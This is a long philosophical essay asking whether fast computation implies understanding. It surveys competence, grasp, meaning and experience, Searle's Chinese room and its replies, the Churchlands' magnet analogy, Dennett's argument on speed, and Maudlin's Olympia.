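# Does Fast Computation Imply Understanding? Narrow AI, General Intelligence and the Missing Definition

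## Speed, scale and what it means to understand

A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than any mathematician and almost never makes a mistake, but few people would say that it understands numbers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) wrote that his car and his adding machine "understand nothing", since "they are not in that line of business". People do say that an adding machine knows how to add, but Searle thought they were speaking figuratively, attributing their own purposes to the tools that serve them.

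The calculator is an easy case partly because it does so little. Other programs now write essays, translate, and pass bar exams, and people disagree about whether these programs understand. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2024 that they had "learned to understand human language", a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the same programs as having wide abilities but not "human-like understanding".

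The disagreement is about whether quick, correct answers across many tasks show that a system understands them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) summarizes each side's case as a question. One side asks how these systems could adapt to tasks that nobody specified in their training without genuine understanding. The other asks how they could fail in the ways they do if they had any. Both questions sound decisive, which suggests that the two sides mean different things by "understanding". The paper attributes the stalemate to the lack of an agreed framework for the word.

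### How a machine arrives at an answer

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or a machine can follow without knowing what the steps are for. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers, for example, takes 64 single-digit products and many additions, and anyone who follows the rules gets the right result. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a person with written instructions who could produce legal and sensible moves without having heard of the game.

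Speed is the number of computational steps a machine carries out per second. A person who works out one single-digit product a second needs just over a minute for 64 of them, while a processor that carries out a billion steps a second needs a small fraction of a second. Scale is how much computing power, data, model size or number of parallel copies a system uses. A thousand calculators working in parallel take as long as one calculator to finish a single product, but they can finish a thousand products in that time. Compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, is roughly speed multiplied by the number of processors and the time they run.

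Machines can look up an answer or search for one instead of working it out. A lookup table is a list that pairs each possible input with a stored output. A 12 × 12 times table has 144 entries, but a table for every pair of numbers of up to eight digits would have ten million billion. Search means generating and checking many possibilities. To find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, a program can try dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it reaches 89, which goes in exactly 97 times.

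A large language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets automatically from examples. Engineers train it first to predict what comes next in a text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the network processes text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of processing stages, called attention blocks, then adjusts each list based on the text before it. The list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

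Language models are first trained only to predict the next token. Researchers were surprised to find that networks trained this way on enough text could solve a wide range of tasks, and by 2025 their successors had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. This breadth reopened the question of whether fast computation implies understanding, which the calculator seemed to have settled.

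### Four things the word can mean

Competence, grasp, meaning and experience all go by the name of understanding.

Competence is reliably correct behaviour on a task, however the system produces it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) applies this standard to a man who always answers multiplication problems correctly. Under its definition, he knows multiplication whether he memorised it, learned it from a teacher or reinvented it. By design, the definition does not settle whether his learning involved any understanding.

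When people perform a task well, we take it as a sign that they understand it, and we are usually right. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why. Nobody could check that a student sorts every poem in the world correctly into haiku and non-haiku. An exam needs only a few questions because people misunderstand haiku in a limited number of ways, and a good examiner tests for those. This method depends on how people make mistakes, so a system that went wrong in ways no student does could pass the exam without understanding the concept.

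Grasp is seeing how things are connected. A person who has it can explain, predict what would happen if the case were different, and apply a principle to an unfamiliar case. Most philosophers who write about understanding mean something like this. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm asks what we gain when we move from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did. His earlier article *The Value of Understanding* (2011) finds the same idea in the Greek word *episteme*, which he describes as the good of being able to see how the parts of the world are systematically related.

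The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), makes "the grasping of relations between items of information" central to understanding, beyond the requirement that what a person understands must be true. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt look at the abilities that result, namely applying the understanding to new cases and drawing new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict which other parts a change in one part will affect.

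Grimm compares this to a moving map of causes. Suppose Z drives S, and S drives both R and X. Someone who has merely memorised a diagram of these links can redraw it, but someone who has grasped it can tell you that changing Z will change R and that changing X will not.

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) propose a general test of whether a scientific theory is intelligible, and they hold that which theories pass depends on context and changes over time. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) restate the test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, saying that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. The counterpart in arithmetic would be seeing at once that 398 × 51 is a little over 20,000, so a display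 reading 202,980 must be wrong. A calculator does the exact calculation without this recognition. It returns 20,298, but if someone presses a wrong key, it returns the answer to a different problem just as readily.

Krenn and his co-authors also imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They argue that scientists would prize it but still be dissatisfied, because they would want to know how the predictions come about. The scientists would lack understanding, and the thought experiment leaves open whether the oracle has any.

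Some recent work measures understanding by compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats deeper understanding as having a more accurate and more compressed mental model, and explanation as trying to get that model into somebody else's head. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to the internal workings of language models. Its highest grade of understanding is for a model that no longer relies on memorised facts and has found a compact mechanism that connects them. This idea fits the difference between memorising 144 products and knowing a rule that gives those products and any others. But compression isn't enough for understanding, because a calculator's circuit is also a compact rule for multiplication, yet the calculator can't explain the rule or use it on a problem that isn't already set up as a multiplication.

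Philosophers disagree about whether grasp is anything more than knowledge. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand why something happened is to know a correct explanation of it, and that the abilities involved are "especially unspecial". Bradford Skow objects that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red. Grimm answers that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. For example, I can understand that my eyes are watering because I am chopping onions, without knowing the chemistry. On Khalifa's view, a machine that held correct explanations in the way that people hold knowledge would already understand, whereas on Elgin's view someone would still have to find out what it could do with them.

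Words and thoughts have meaning when they are about something. Philosophers call this intentionality, a technical term that has little to do with intending. A desire for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought can even be about something that does not exist, such as Harry Potter. The "7" on a calculator's display is about the number seven because people read it that way. Searle held that every symbol in a computer likewise gets its meaning from someone outside the computer. His example was the word "hamburger", which most of us can use because we have seen or eaten hamburgers.

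*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews arguments that a system trained only on text could still use words meaningfully. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice or a prime number, and a system could learn from text the relations that give such words their meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that we can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without ever having had contact with either, because we belong to a community with a history of using those names. Language models learn from that community's writing, so their words may refer to the same things. This second argument seems stronger for names than for words like "hamburger", because most speakers have also encountered hamburgers themselves.

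Experience is the feeling of a sentence in a familiar language making sense, or of a proof becoming clear. Searle's later writing ties understanding closely to consciousness, while De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has good evidence that it is not sufficient. People commonly feel that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be quite wrong. Conspiracy theories also give their believers a strong sense of understanding. It is harder to show that the feeling is not necessary, because we have to imagine someone who can do everything a person with understanding does and feels nothing in particular while doing it. Plenty of routine expert work may be like that.

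### Five cases

The same five cases come out differently depending on the sense of the word.

| Case | Competence | Grasp | Meaning | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | Yes, at arithmetic | No | Only what users read into it | No |
| Child who has memorised the times table | Yes, as far as the table goes | Not yet | Yes, if the child can count | Perhaps a mistaken sense of it |
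| Clever Hans, the counting horse | Only with the right person in view | None of arithmetic | None of number | Unknown |
| Toddler | Patchy | A little | Yes, for some words | Presumably |
| Slow but sound reasoner | Yes, given time | Yes | Yes | Presumably |

A child who has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can say that seven eights are 56 faster than a classmate who works it out. But the classmate can also find seven thirteens by adding another seven to seven twelves, and can explain how seven nines follows from seven eights. The first child can do neither, and 144 correct answers from the table would not have revealed this. Still, it would be odd to say that this child understands nothing. If the child can count out seven apples, then the child means seven by the word "seven", and the calculator does not.

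Clever Hans was a horse who appeared to answer simple sums by stamping his hoof. Investigators discovered that he was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. His answers were right and his trainer was not cheating, but Hans could not give them unless he could see someone who provided the cues. He was impressively good at reading people, and his admirers mistook this for skill at arithmetic. So even a claim of competence goes beyond a run of correct answers. It is also a claim about what would happen under different conditions, which can only be tested by changing them.

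A toddler, by contrast, would fail almost any written test of language and gets many sentences wrong, but when a toddler points at a dog and says "dog", the word is about the dog. We credit toddlers, and even dogs, with a limited understanding of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Searle adds that when we do this, we may not be claiming anything about hidden conscious states.

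Someone who takes a week over a problem that a colleague solves in an hour does not seem to understand it any less, provided they get it right, can explain each step, and can say what would change if the assumptions did. Daniel Dennett thought that speed was "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is going on in time to act on it will not survive long. Tim Maudlin replied that even extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking. The encyclopedia entry supports Maudlin's view, at least about understanding. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

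Dennett's point does hold for tasks with a deadline, such as driving or catching a ball, where a late answer is a wrong one. Speed is part of competence at these tasks, but it is not part of grasp or meaning.

### Schank's definition, Searle's zero and the demand for a test

Searle's dispute over the story-reading programs of the 1970s shows how far two people can go in contradicting each other about understanding before they have to agree on what the word means. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs to answer questions about short stories. In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), Schank described understanding as fitting new information into an already organised view of the world. That view took the form of scripts, each a standard chain of events for a familiar situation. The restaurant script ran through entering, ordering, eating and leaving, with each action setting up the conditions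 for the next. When a story mentioned a restaurant, the program called up the script, fitted the sentences into it, and filled in what the story had left out, such as the customer sitting down.

Searle gave an example of what Schank's programs could do. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, even though the story doesn't include that detail, and Schank's programs could give the same answer.

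In 1978 Schank explained that, for one of the programs, SAM, understanding a story meant being able to build "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what took place. Anyone could check whether SAM met this modest, technical definition by printing out the chain and comparing it with the story. By this standard, SAM understood some stories about restaurants.

Searle judged that the same programs' understanding "is zero". His critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and he agreed. He understood stories in English well, in French less well, in German even less, and in Chinese not at all. But he wrote that he needed only clear cases of no understanding, and he counted the computer as one, along with the adding machine. His best-known argument for this describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but knows no Chinese. It has drawn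 replies ever since.

Schank's claim that SAM understood and Searle's denial can both be true, because they used "understand" differently. SAM could have linked "order" to "eat" to "pay" in the right causal order, which is a narrow kind of understanding, even though nothing in it was about hamburgers. Searle recognized this reading but dismissed it. He said that if his opponents meant only that a program understands in the loose sense in which a door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, their claim was not worth discussing. He was arguing against the stronger claim, which he found in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that the cognition in computers is exactly the same as in people, and the two sides do disagree about that. By 2015 Schank had moved toward Searle's use of the word, and held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

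Simon went on defending the bolder claim. In a 2002 paper with Stuart Eisenstadt, *A Chinese Room that Understands*, he conceded that a program which passes for human in conversation does not necessarily understand, but argued that a computer can be programmed so that it convincingly meets our ordinary criteria for understanding. He and Eisenstadt argued that nobody could settle this "without employing a definition of the term 'understand' that can provide a test". They took their definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for whom understanding a word means having its intension, roughly the rule that picks out the things the word applies to. They examined three existing programs, found that these linked words to what they stood for through sensory input, and concluded that computers understand. They even thought this was easier to establish for a machine than for a person, because one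 can inspect the machine's workings.

Their demand is fair, and most arguments on the subject don't meet it, but their confidence in the result is harder to share. Someone who thinks that meaning takes more than a rule for sorting inputs will accept everything they report about the programs and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on a definition that assumes such a rule is enough. They also compare Searle's man with the Chinese rule book to Clever Hans and say that close observation would expose him, but they don't explain how the observation would work.

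*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) ties machine understanding of a statement to five measurable tests. The machine must check the statement against what it already holds, connect its terms to known things, derive consequences with a traceable record, act on it by running the relevant computations, and report the limits of what it knows. The paper does not claim that a system that passes all five is intelligent in any wider sense. A well-built database might pass, while a toddler would fail nearly all of them. That is no objection for an engineer choosing a database, but it shows that the tests have little to do with what we admire in the toddler.

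The gap between competence and understanding shows up in behaviour. A child who has memorised the multiplication table and a classmate who can work it out give the same answers until someone asks for seven times thirteen, which only the classmate can answer. Steven Pinker has suggested that the whole dispute is about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use outside certain stereotyped conditions, and that it has no scientific interest. He may be right about some uses of the word, but he is wrong about this gap.

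In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The split could reflect disagreement over one question, but it could equally well mean that respondents interpreted the question differently. A comparison the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made in 2023 supports both a yes and a no. She said that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that humans understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions with the equations but without a deep understanding of why the equations are what they are.

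### What each version of the inference still has to prove

If understanding means competence, then answering correctly over many tasks is nearly enough to show that a system understands them. We only need to check that the tests would have exposed a system that relied on unintended cues, as the horse Clever Hans did.

If understanding means grasp, the argument also needs the premise that nothing without grasp could correctly answer so many questions of such different kinds. That premise is a claim about what stored answers and search can achieve, and about how a system copes when someone alters the question, so evidence can count for or against it. Breadth helps the argument in a way that speed does not, because a system that handles very many unfamiliar cases is less likely to have memorised them all.

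More correct answers do little to show that a machine's words have meaning. Searle and Piantadosi could agree about every sentence a language model produces and still disagree about whether its words refer to anything, because they differ over what reference is. Correct answers are even weaker evidence of experience. We assume other people have experiences partly because of how they behave and partly because they are built as we are, but with a machine we have only its behaviour to go on.

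## Whether running a program faster could produce understanding

Doubling a calculator's speed only gets you the same products sooner. It is harder to say whether the same holds for understanding, because there is no program that everyone agrees understands and that we could slow down to see what happens. Philosophers have had to rely on thought experiments instead, and most have started from one that John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man doing the work of a computer's processor, to show that no program could produce understanding by itself. But a man would run the program far more slowly than a processor, and some of Searle's critics think this slowness explains why people find his conclusion so convincing.

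### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch with those of another purely by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, as in Roger Schank's story-reading programs, and they call the symbols he passes back answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

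He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. Yet he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones, although he has "everything that artificial intelligence can put into me by way of a program". He knows what English words mean, for example that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but he doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean, only which squiggle goes with which.

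Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, laid out the argument as premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. A thought about the last election is about the election.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
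4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room supports the third premise, which has been the subject of most of the dispute. Searle thought this premise was a logical truth and offered a second story to show why. The man in the room gets bored and decides to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The rules work equally well on either reading, so nothing in them makes the symbols Chinese.

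This argument works well for symbols that only ever lead to other symbols. Many critics therefore propose the robot reply, which puts the computer in a body with cameras and arms. If the symbol for "hamburger" turned up whenever a hamburger came into view, it would look perverse to read the symbols as being about the stock market. Searle answered that a camera only gives the man in the room more symbols. The digits might arrive on a ticker tape, and he would have no idea that they came from a camera. Jerry Fodor, whose exchange with Searle is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong.

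Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he left open whether people might one day build a thinking machine from other materials. Such a machine would need causal powers at least equal to those of brains, just as an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He argued against the view he called strong AI, that the right program produces a mind in anything that runs it, even a contraption made of old beer cans.

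### Who would be doing the understanding

Defenders of the systems reply, the most common response, agree that the man understands no Chinese. They say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands.

Searle imagined the man memorising the rules and symbols, doing all the calculations in his head, and leaving the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still has no idea what the Chinese word for hamburger means. One could reply that his head contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the only reason to believe in the second was that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough.

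Searle's answer assumes that if the man in the room doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. The logician Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, imagines the people outside asking about more than restaurants. If they ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. With a larger program, the room might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny knowing any Chinese. Any understanding there would therefore belong to someone other than Searle.

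*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) gives the clearest example of the same mistake. Someone might claim that running a certain program produces a toothache, but nobody would expect a man in a room who runs it by hand to get one. Any pain would belong to whatever the program produced, while the man's neurons would go on producing his own mind as before. Maudlin thought Searle had not ruled out two separate minds existing at once.

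The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that, when someone carries out a program by hand, a disembodied understanding exists alongside him without touching his own awareness. Many people will share his reaction. Still, the critics have shown that "there is no understanding" doesn't follow from "he doesn't understand", and Searle needs that inference. They haven't shown that the room understands anything, only that asking the man won't settle whether it does.

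### A magnet in a dark room

If working out one reply takes a trillion steps, and the man completes one step every second without sleeping, his first reply will take about 32,000 years. A processor that carries out a trillion steps a second would take one second.

Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, thinks the slowness of the Chinese room alone gives Searle's conclusion much of its appeal, because it is hard to picture intelligence in something as slow as a post office. Searle insisted that speed was irrelevant, since a slow thinker should still be a thinker. Suber replies that if speed is irrelevant, then Searle changed something that didn't matter when he slowed the program down, and the change pushed our intuitions toward his conclusion.

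In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland make the point with an example from physics. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have argued that light can't be electromagnetic because electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. As evidence, the sceptic could have described a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory the magnet gives off electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it stays pitch-black.

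The sceptic is wrong. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, and a man's arm might manage one or two, so the magnet is too slow by a factor of around 10<sup>15</sup>. It does produce waves of the same kind as light, but the human eye can't see them. Maxwell could have said this in the 1860s, but people would have laughed at him. The Churchlands think that he should reject the sceptic's third premise, say that the dark room proves nothing, and go on with his research, and that defenders of AI should answer Searle the same way. They think Searle's third premise already contains 90 percent of his conclusion.

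Searle replied that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetism explains light entirely by physical causes, and further research could reveal more of them. The 0s and 1s of a program have no physical properties to discover, because anything can serve as a 0 or a 1. If the Churchlands mean the abstract program, it has no causal powers and the analogy fails. If they mean the hardware, the analogy holds but doesn't help strong AI, whose defenders say that hardware doesn't matter.

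I find the first half of this dilemma less secure than the second, because nobody thinks an abstract program does anything. A running program is a physical process, and what it does next depends on how the machine is organised. In David Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could reply that a cake also needs flour, and that he has always made the same point about brains.

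The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that Searle, in his Chinese room example, "has slowed down the mental computations" until we no longer think of them as understanding, because understanding is ordinarily much faster. Since this is a claim about how we judge understanding, it removes a reason for saying that the slow room lacks it without giving us a reason to say that a fast room has it.

The comparison with light can also work against Pinker. Slowly oscillating electromagnetic waves aren't visible light. If "understanding" names only what happens above a certain rate, as "visible light" does, then slowing the program down removes it. If the word is like "electromagnetic wave", which applies at any rate, then the slow version also understands and we merely fail to notice. The magnet example doesn't show which comparison is right.

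### Two machines a million times apart

The best case that speed matters comes from Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's fiercest critics. *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987) describes two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other, perhaps because someone built it from beer cans and string. In one sense they have the same abilities, since for any input they would eventually give the same output. But only the fast machine can steer a body through the world, because what it does in a second takes the slow one eleven and a half days. Dennett says that for this reason we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

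Dennett thinks speed matters relative to the surroundings, and that no particular number of steps per second produces something new. If everything that mattered in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. The slowed creature would be, in Dennett's words, worse than moronic in our world.

Dennett uses this to separate two claims that he thinks people confuse. He labels them with his own initial and Searle's:

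- **(S)** No program by itself could ever be enough to produce what a human brain produces, namely mental states that are about something.
- **(D)** Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to produce what a human brain produces, namely control of the swift, intelligent, purposeful activity of normal human beings.

Searle accepts (S), which Dennett thinks is incoherent. Dennett thinks (D) might be true, simply because no electronic computer could run the right program fast enough.

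He starts with a flat, two-dimensional world, where nerves couldn't cross without colliding but signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A creature there could in principle have a nervous system of any complexity, but it would be slow. A serial computer, which does one thing at a time, is slow in a similar way. It can eventually compute anything that a parallel machine can, but not soon enough for tasks such as recognising patterns or searching memory. So real-time intelligence probably needs massive parallel processing, which brains have.

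Dennett took his figure for the amount of processing from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who put the brain's average rate at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The parallel computers of the day ran at about 10<sup>10</sup>, five orders of magnitude slower. The cost of computing speed had fallen tenfold five times in thirty-five years, so the same rate of progress would close the gap in another thirty-five, around 2022. Sejnowski doubted that electronics could reach that speed but thought that optical computing might.

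Computers reached Sejnowski's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on schedule. In 2022 the Frontier supercomputer passed 10<sup>18</sup>, a thousand times that figure. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released the same year, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second.

The comparison is rough, because a chip's operation is a simple sum or multiplication and nobody knows how many of those equal one signal between two neurons. Dennett also warned that Sejnowski's figure might be orders of magnitude too low. If each neuron uses its own molecules to compute, an idea he took from the biologist Jacques Monod, then a chip simulating those molecules might never match their speed. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that molecular computing couldn't help the brain, because the results would have to spread through the cell by slow diffusion, which would cancel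 out the time saved. Dennett called this line of argument "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn". If the true figure were a thousand times Sejnowski's, a machine like Frontier would still match it, but if it were a million times higher, none of these machines would come close.

Dennett said that if he ever saw something moving about with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling it. Part of that bet now looks mistaken, since language models hold conversations faster than people can type and driverless cars carry passengers through traffic. Neither example refutes (D), which covers everything that normal people do, with their bodies as well as with words. But Dennett took (D) seriously mainly because machines lacked raw speed, and that is largely no longer true.

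None of this affects (S). By Dennett's account, Searle conceded that a silicon device might perfectly mimic a human brain's responses in real time, but held that it still "might be a total zombie", behaving like us without any inner experience. Dennett objected that this made the brain's special powers undetectable. He joked that left-handers' brains might only mimic the real thing, and we couldn't find out by asking them.

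Dennett and Searle argued about this again in The New York Review of Books in 1995. Dennett wrote that *Fast Thinking* had shown all three of Searle's premises to be false in the sense the argument requires. Searle reread the chapter and found "nothing of the sort". He said Dennett had mistaken his claims about meaning for claims about consciousness, and had assumed that anything that behaves as if it has a mind has one.

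Searle has a point about that assumption. In the 1987 chapter, Dennett argues that a program running on a fast enough machine has derived meaning, the kind that words on a page have, and that no other kind exists, even in people. Anyone who accepts this will reject Searle's argument with or without the comparison between the two machines. Someone who thinks that our own thoughts have a more basic kind of meaning will agree that the slow machine is useless in traffic but question whether that has anything to do with meaning.

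### Does the pace change the computation?

Behind much of this dispute is a short argument that applies to any program:

1. Whether a system understands depends on which computation it carries out.
2. Speed does not change which computation that is.
3. So speed alone neither creates nor removes understanding.

The second premise follows from the usual definition of a computation. Alan Turing's model of a computer, the Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table. For each state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next, but not how long this takes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes computation in the same way in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, though he thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In a passage quoted in *only what is alive can be conscious*, he writes that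 there could be "a microsecond or a million years" between one step and the next, and it would still be the same computation. He argues that brains are different because time matters to how they work.

Maudlin imagines a computer that carries out one step every thousand years and spends 999 of those years in pieces scattered over a wide area. Anyone who thinks that the right computation is enough for a conscious experience must accept that this machine has one, spread over billions of years. Maudlin calls that "exceedingly odd" but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. On this view, slowness gives no extra reason to reject a computational theory of the mind, though it could still matter to thought in other ways. Maudlin rejects such theories of consciousness on other grounds.

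The philosopher Derek Shiller asks what would happen if we paused a computation in the middle of an experience and restarted it a thousand years later. Would the experience stretch over the gap, or would the subject feel nothing during it? The question appears in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness. If the first premise is true, the subject couldn't notice the gap, because the machine restarts in exactly the state in which it stopped. Suber compares this to a film shown at one frame a second. We would see the gaps, but it makes little sense to ask whether the characters notice them. Ordinary computers pause programs many times a second to let others run, and a paused program resumes as if it had never stopped, unless it checks the clock.

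That exception matters because a program that takes in anything from the changing world is in effect looking at a clock. Suppose Dennett's two machines both try to catch a ball that stays in the air for one second. The fast one takes a hundred pictures a second, and the slow one takes a picture every 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. If one of the slow machine's pictures shows the ball leaving the thrower's hand, the next shows an empty field. The two machines have the same program but receive different inputs, so they go through different states. The second premise is therefore true of a program with a given set of inputs, but a program operating in the world gets inputs that depend on how fast it runs.

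In some tasks, timing is also part of the task itself. J. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein argue, according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, that a proper account of real-time computing must treat correct timing as part of what the system computes. On this account, a program that plans how to catch something an hour too late has done a different computation from one that plans it in time. This fits badly with the idea that a computation doesn't depend on the material that carries it out, since some materials are too slow. The paper treats this as a reason to adopt a richer idea of computation rather than to abandon the computational view of the mind.

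Dennett's point makes an exception to the second premise, but only for tasks with deadlines. Even in those tasks, once the machine is fast enough to catch the ball, running it ten times faster does not help it catch the ball. Slowness harms its grasp much less, because a slow machine given a recording of the throw can still work out where the ball would have landed and what would have happened in a strong wind. Slowness also need not break the link between the machine's symbols and the things they stand for, since a stored photograph of a hamburger still comes from a hamburger, however long the machine takes to process it.

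The first premise is weaker, and Searle denied it outright. Some properties do depend on the speed of the parts. Suber gives the example of a balloon, which shrinks in the cold because the air molecules inside it slow down. If understanding resembled air pressure, a mind might fade as its parts slowed down. Suber also considers that it might cut out like an engine, or stay just as sharp and only become slower. The first premise implies the last of these, but Searle couldn't rule out the other two on his own view. He held that particular neurons firing in particular places cause states like thirst, and firing at a thousandth of the normal rate might not cause them. When he called speed irrelevant, he was applying strong AI's own principle that only the program matters.

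Maudlin also challenges the first premise, taking understanding to mean experience. He designs a machine called Olympia that does very little while running one particular program on one particular input. An arm moves along a row of water troughs, filling some and emptying others in an order its builder fixed in advance. Beside each trough, an idle machine is ready to take over if the water level isn't what the builder expected. Olympia counts as running the program only when these machines are connected, because only then would it have responded correctly to other inputs. But they never move in this run, so the physical activity is the same whether or not they are connected. Maudlin thinks a conscious experience must depend on the physical activity going on at the time, and he concludes that it can't depend on the computation. Valerie Gray Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects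 that he misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory remains possible.

Recent defenders of the first premise define computation as more than a sequence of steps. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) also requires the right causal organisation, which must show up in how the system would respond if someone interfered with its parts. You could label the states of a rock so that they matched the steps of a thought, but the rock wouldn't respond to interference as a thinker would. On this view, Searle's room doesn't understand if it only matches symbols by a rule book. But if the whole room had the same causal organisation as someone who understands, Searle's side would have to say what was still missing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives Searle's own answer, that a simulated mind lacks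 the causal powers that produce a real one, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Neither side has a way to detect these additional powers or to show that they don't exist.

### Why neither side expects speed to be enough

Hardly anyone on either side of the debate over Searle's Chinese room thinks that the room would start to understand Chinese if the man inside simply worked faster. Searle's reason is that running a program is not enough for understanding at any speed. He extended this argument to the parallel networks that were becoming popular in the 1980s by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of people who each do the work of one unit in such a network. None of them knows Chinese, and one man could compute anything they compute together, given enough time. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computation, neither does the gym.

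The Churchlands agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they attribute this to the way it computes. They point out that faster processors had not made up for the wrong organisation in the computers of the late 1970s, which sent signals about a million times faster than nerves do but took far longer than an animal's visual system to recognise an object. The brain's units are slow, but a great many of them work at once, and a layer in a layered network takes the same time whether it has four units or a hundred million.

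Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that John Searle's imagined gym, in which people play the part of neurons, was far too small. A faithful copy of a brain would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If assembled, they wrote, it might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and the natural assumption would be that it could think. This is inconsistent with the view that thought requires high speed.

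Defenders of strong AI also conclude that running a program faster doesn't produce understanding, though they start by assuming that the right program is enough for a mind. On that assumption, the right program is already a mind at one step a century, and speeding it up adds nothing. Speed doesn't fix the wrong program either. In Vernor Vinge's example, a dog's mind running at enormous speed is still a dog's mind. Dennett is the exception, because on his account a speed increase alone can turn something that isn't a mind into one, provided it is already running the right program.

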